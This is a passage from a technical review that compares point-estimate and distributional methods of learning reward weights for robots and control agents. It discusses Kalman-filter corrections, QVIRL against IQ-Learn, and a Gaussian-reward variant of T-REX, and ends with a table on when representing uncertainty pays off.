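This study also uses an earlier version of the location error. The system's errors ranged from 0.009 to 0.025, while random ratings scored between 2.06 and 2.95. But the random ratings had a fixed variance of 1. If the system's variance averaged about 160, dividing by the variance could alone account for the gap. The rankings of features are better evidence that the inference worked. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the system scored 0.84 to 0.97 for features the rescuers wanted to visit, and random weights scored 0.55 to 0.89.

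### Learning from corrections, with and without uncertainty

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) comes much closer to changing only one thing. A simulated robot arm carries a cup of coffee without being told whether the user wants it to pass over a laptop or a table. After each attempt, the user corrects part of its path. Both versions of the robot use the same features and planner.

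The point-estimate version, called the preference perceptron, updates its weights by

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path)

The point-estimate version uses a single learning rate α for all the weights. The version that keeps a distribution replaces α with a matrix K. It computes K with a Kalman filter, a method that updates a Gaussian belief after each noisy observation. Weights with larger variances move further, and each correction also reduces the variances.

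Suppose the robot is already fairly sure about the laptop, with a variance of 0.01, and unsure about the table, with a variance of 1. The noise in the corrections also has a variance of 1. If we ignore links between the two features and assume that each feature changes in step with its weight, the update rates are

0.01 / (0.01 + 1) = 0.01 for the laptop, and 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 for the table.

A push then lowers the path's closeness to each object by 0.2. The Kalman filter lowers the laptop weight by 0.002 and the table weight by 0.1. A perceptron whose learning rate is the average of the two, 0.255, lowers both by about 0.05. The perceptron changes the laptop weight, which was already nearly right, and learns the table weight too slowly.

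In simulations with 48 arrangements of the start position, laptop and table, the Kalman filter learned the weights faster and had lower regret. The simulated user moved only the worst point on the path towards where it should have been, which biased the corrections in a way the filter's Gaussian noise model did not allow for. A third robot used its uncertainty to choose the arrangement for its next correction. This helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

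Losey and O'Malley matched the perceptron's learning rate to the average of the Kalman filter's rates. This keeps the filter from performing better just because it takes larger steps, but the matched rate may not be the best one for the perceptron. They also averaged the estimated weights over 100 simulations before calculating regret. Averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions, so the reported regret may be lower than a typical robot's. The study used only two features and had no human participants.

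The comparison shows how a distribution can improve the best guess, even if the planner doesn't use the variance. The variances summarise how much earlier evidence supports each weight, so the robot can decide how far a new correction should change each weight without keeping all the old corrections. This might help a drone a lot if it had to learn from hundreds of joystick nudges during a flight, but it wouldn't help RINAO, which refits its weights to all the current marks each time.

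### QVIRL against IQ-Learn

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL, which keeps a distribution over Q-values, with IQ-Learn on two simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft between two flags (Lunar Lander) and driving through traffic (Highway). Both methods learned from the same demonstrations by a noisy expert, and the researchers repeated each test ten times.

With few demonstrations, QVIRL reached the expert's level sooner than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. It also predicted the expert's held-out actions well after a single demonstration, while the other methods overfitted at first. This advantage faded with more demonstrations, and all the methods reached the expert's level with 15 on Lunar Lander and three on Highway. QVIRL also outperformed an ensemble of IQ-Learn models when demonstrations were few, so averaging several point estimates did not provide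 the same benefit.

On two Atari games, each method learned from screen pixels and 20 demonstrations. The table gives the average game score with its standard error, and the log score on held-out actions for Space Invaders.

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders | Log score, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 |

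IQ-Learn's average was slightly higher in both games, but the differences were smaller than their standard errors. QVIRL had the better log score, as it did on Pong. Part of that advantage may come from averaging its predictions over its uncertainty, which makes them less extreme. A designer could also make IQ-Learn's predictions less extreme by adjusting them on held-out data, if there were enough data to spare.

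The methods in these tests received the same demonstrations but different prior information. Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the expert's true rationality coefficient β and a prior whose width roughly matched the size of the rewards in Lunar Lander and Highway. A designer trying to discover the reward would know neither. Having the true β may not have mattered much, since in separate tests on small maps with few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one.

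The prior is harder to dismiss as an explanation for QVIRL's advantage, because priors matter most when data are scarce, which is where QVIRL did better. Comparing QVIRL with a version that uses the same network and prior but makes only a single estimate of the Q-values would show how much the distribution added. The current results favour the complete Bayesian method when there are very few demonstrations, but give no reason to expect higher returns from it when there are many.

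#### A Gaussian reward that may not measure uncertainty

Another recent comparison shows that a learned variance may not reflect how uncertain a method should be. In *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Lin and Shin (2025) give each step of a robot's movement a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ². They compare this method with T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward from the same kind of ranked demonstrations.

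The Gaussian version was slightly more accurate than the point-estimate version at ranking the movements of three simulated robots (98.4% to 99.9%, against 97.4% to 99.8%). Robots trained on its mean reward also performed better. But it learned from 5,000 pairs of movement segments, so the data were not sparse, and the robots' training did not use the variance.

The formula for the rankings also has a problem. It scores a movement by adding up

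μ + σ²/2

over its steps. A step with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 therefore counts the same as one with a mean of 2 and no variance. The rankings can't distinguish a reliably good step from a mediocre one with high variance, so the learned variance need not reflect a lack of evidence. The better performance is real, but it is weak evidence for representing uncertainty.

### Choosing between them

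With a short list of features and a few marks, computing the distribution takes almost no extra time once the software has the MAP estimate. Setting a sensible prior and checking that the stated uncertainty can be trusted take more effort.

Neither approach helps much if the features leave out what the operator cares about, so adding the missing feature should come first. Otherwise, the choice depends mainly on how the system will use the result.

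| Consideration | A point estimate suffices when | A distribution pays when | What the distribution costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence | Demonstrations are plentiful and cover the situations ahead | A few marks leave several weights uncertain | A second or two for a few marks, but possibly hours for long demonstrations |
| Planning | Only the average result matters | Some mistakes would be much worse than others | Lower average performance, and the work of checking the tails |
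| New evidence | The software can refit to all the old evidence each time | The software must update as it goes and discard old inputs | Storage for a variance or covariance for every pair of weights |
| Questions | Nobody can answer, or no answer would change the plan | An answer could change the plan | The user's attention, and time to choose the question |
| New places | Features occur together in the same way as before | A trail and a stream that always ran together now separate | A prior that someone has to set and test |
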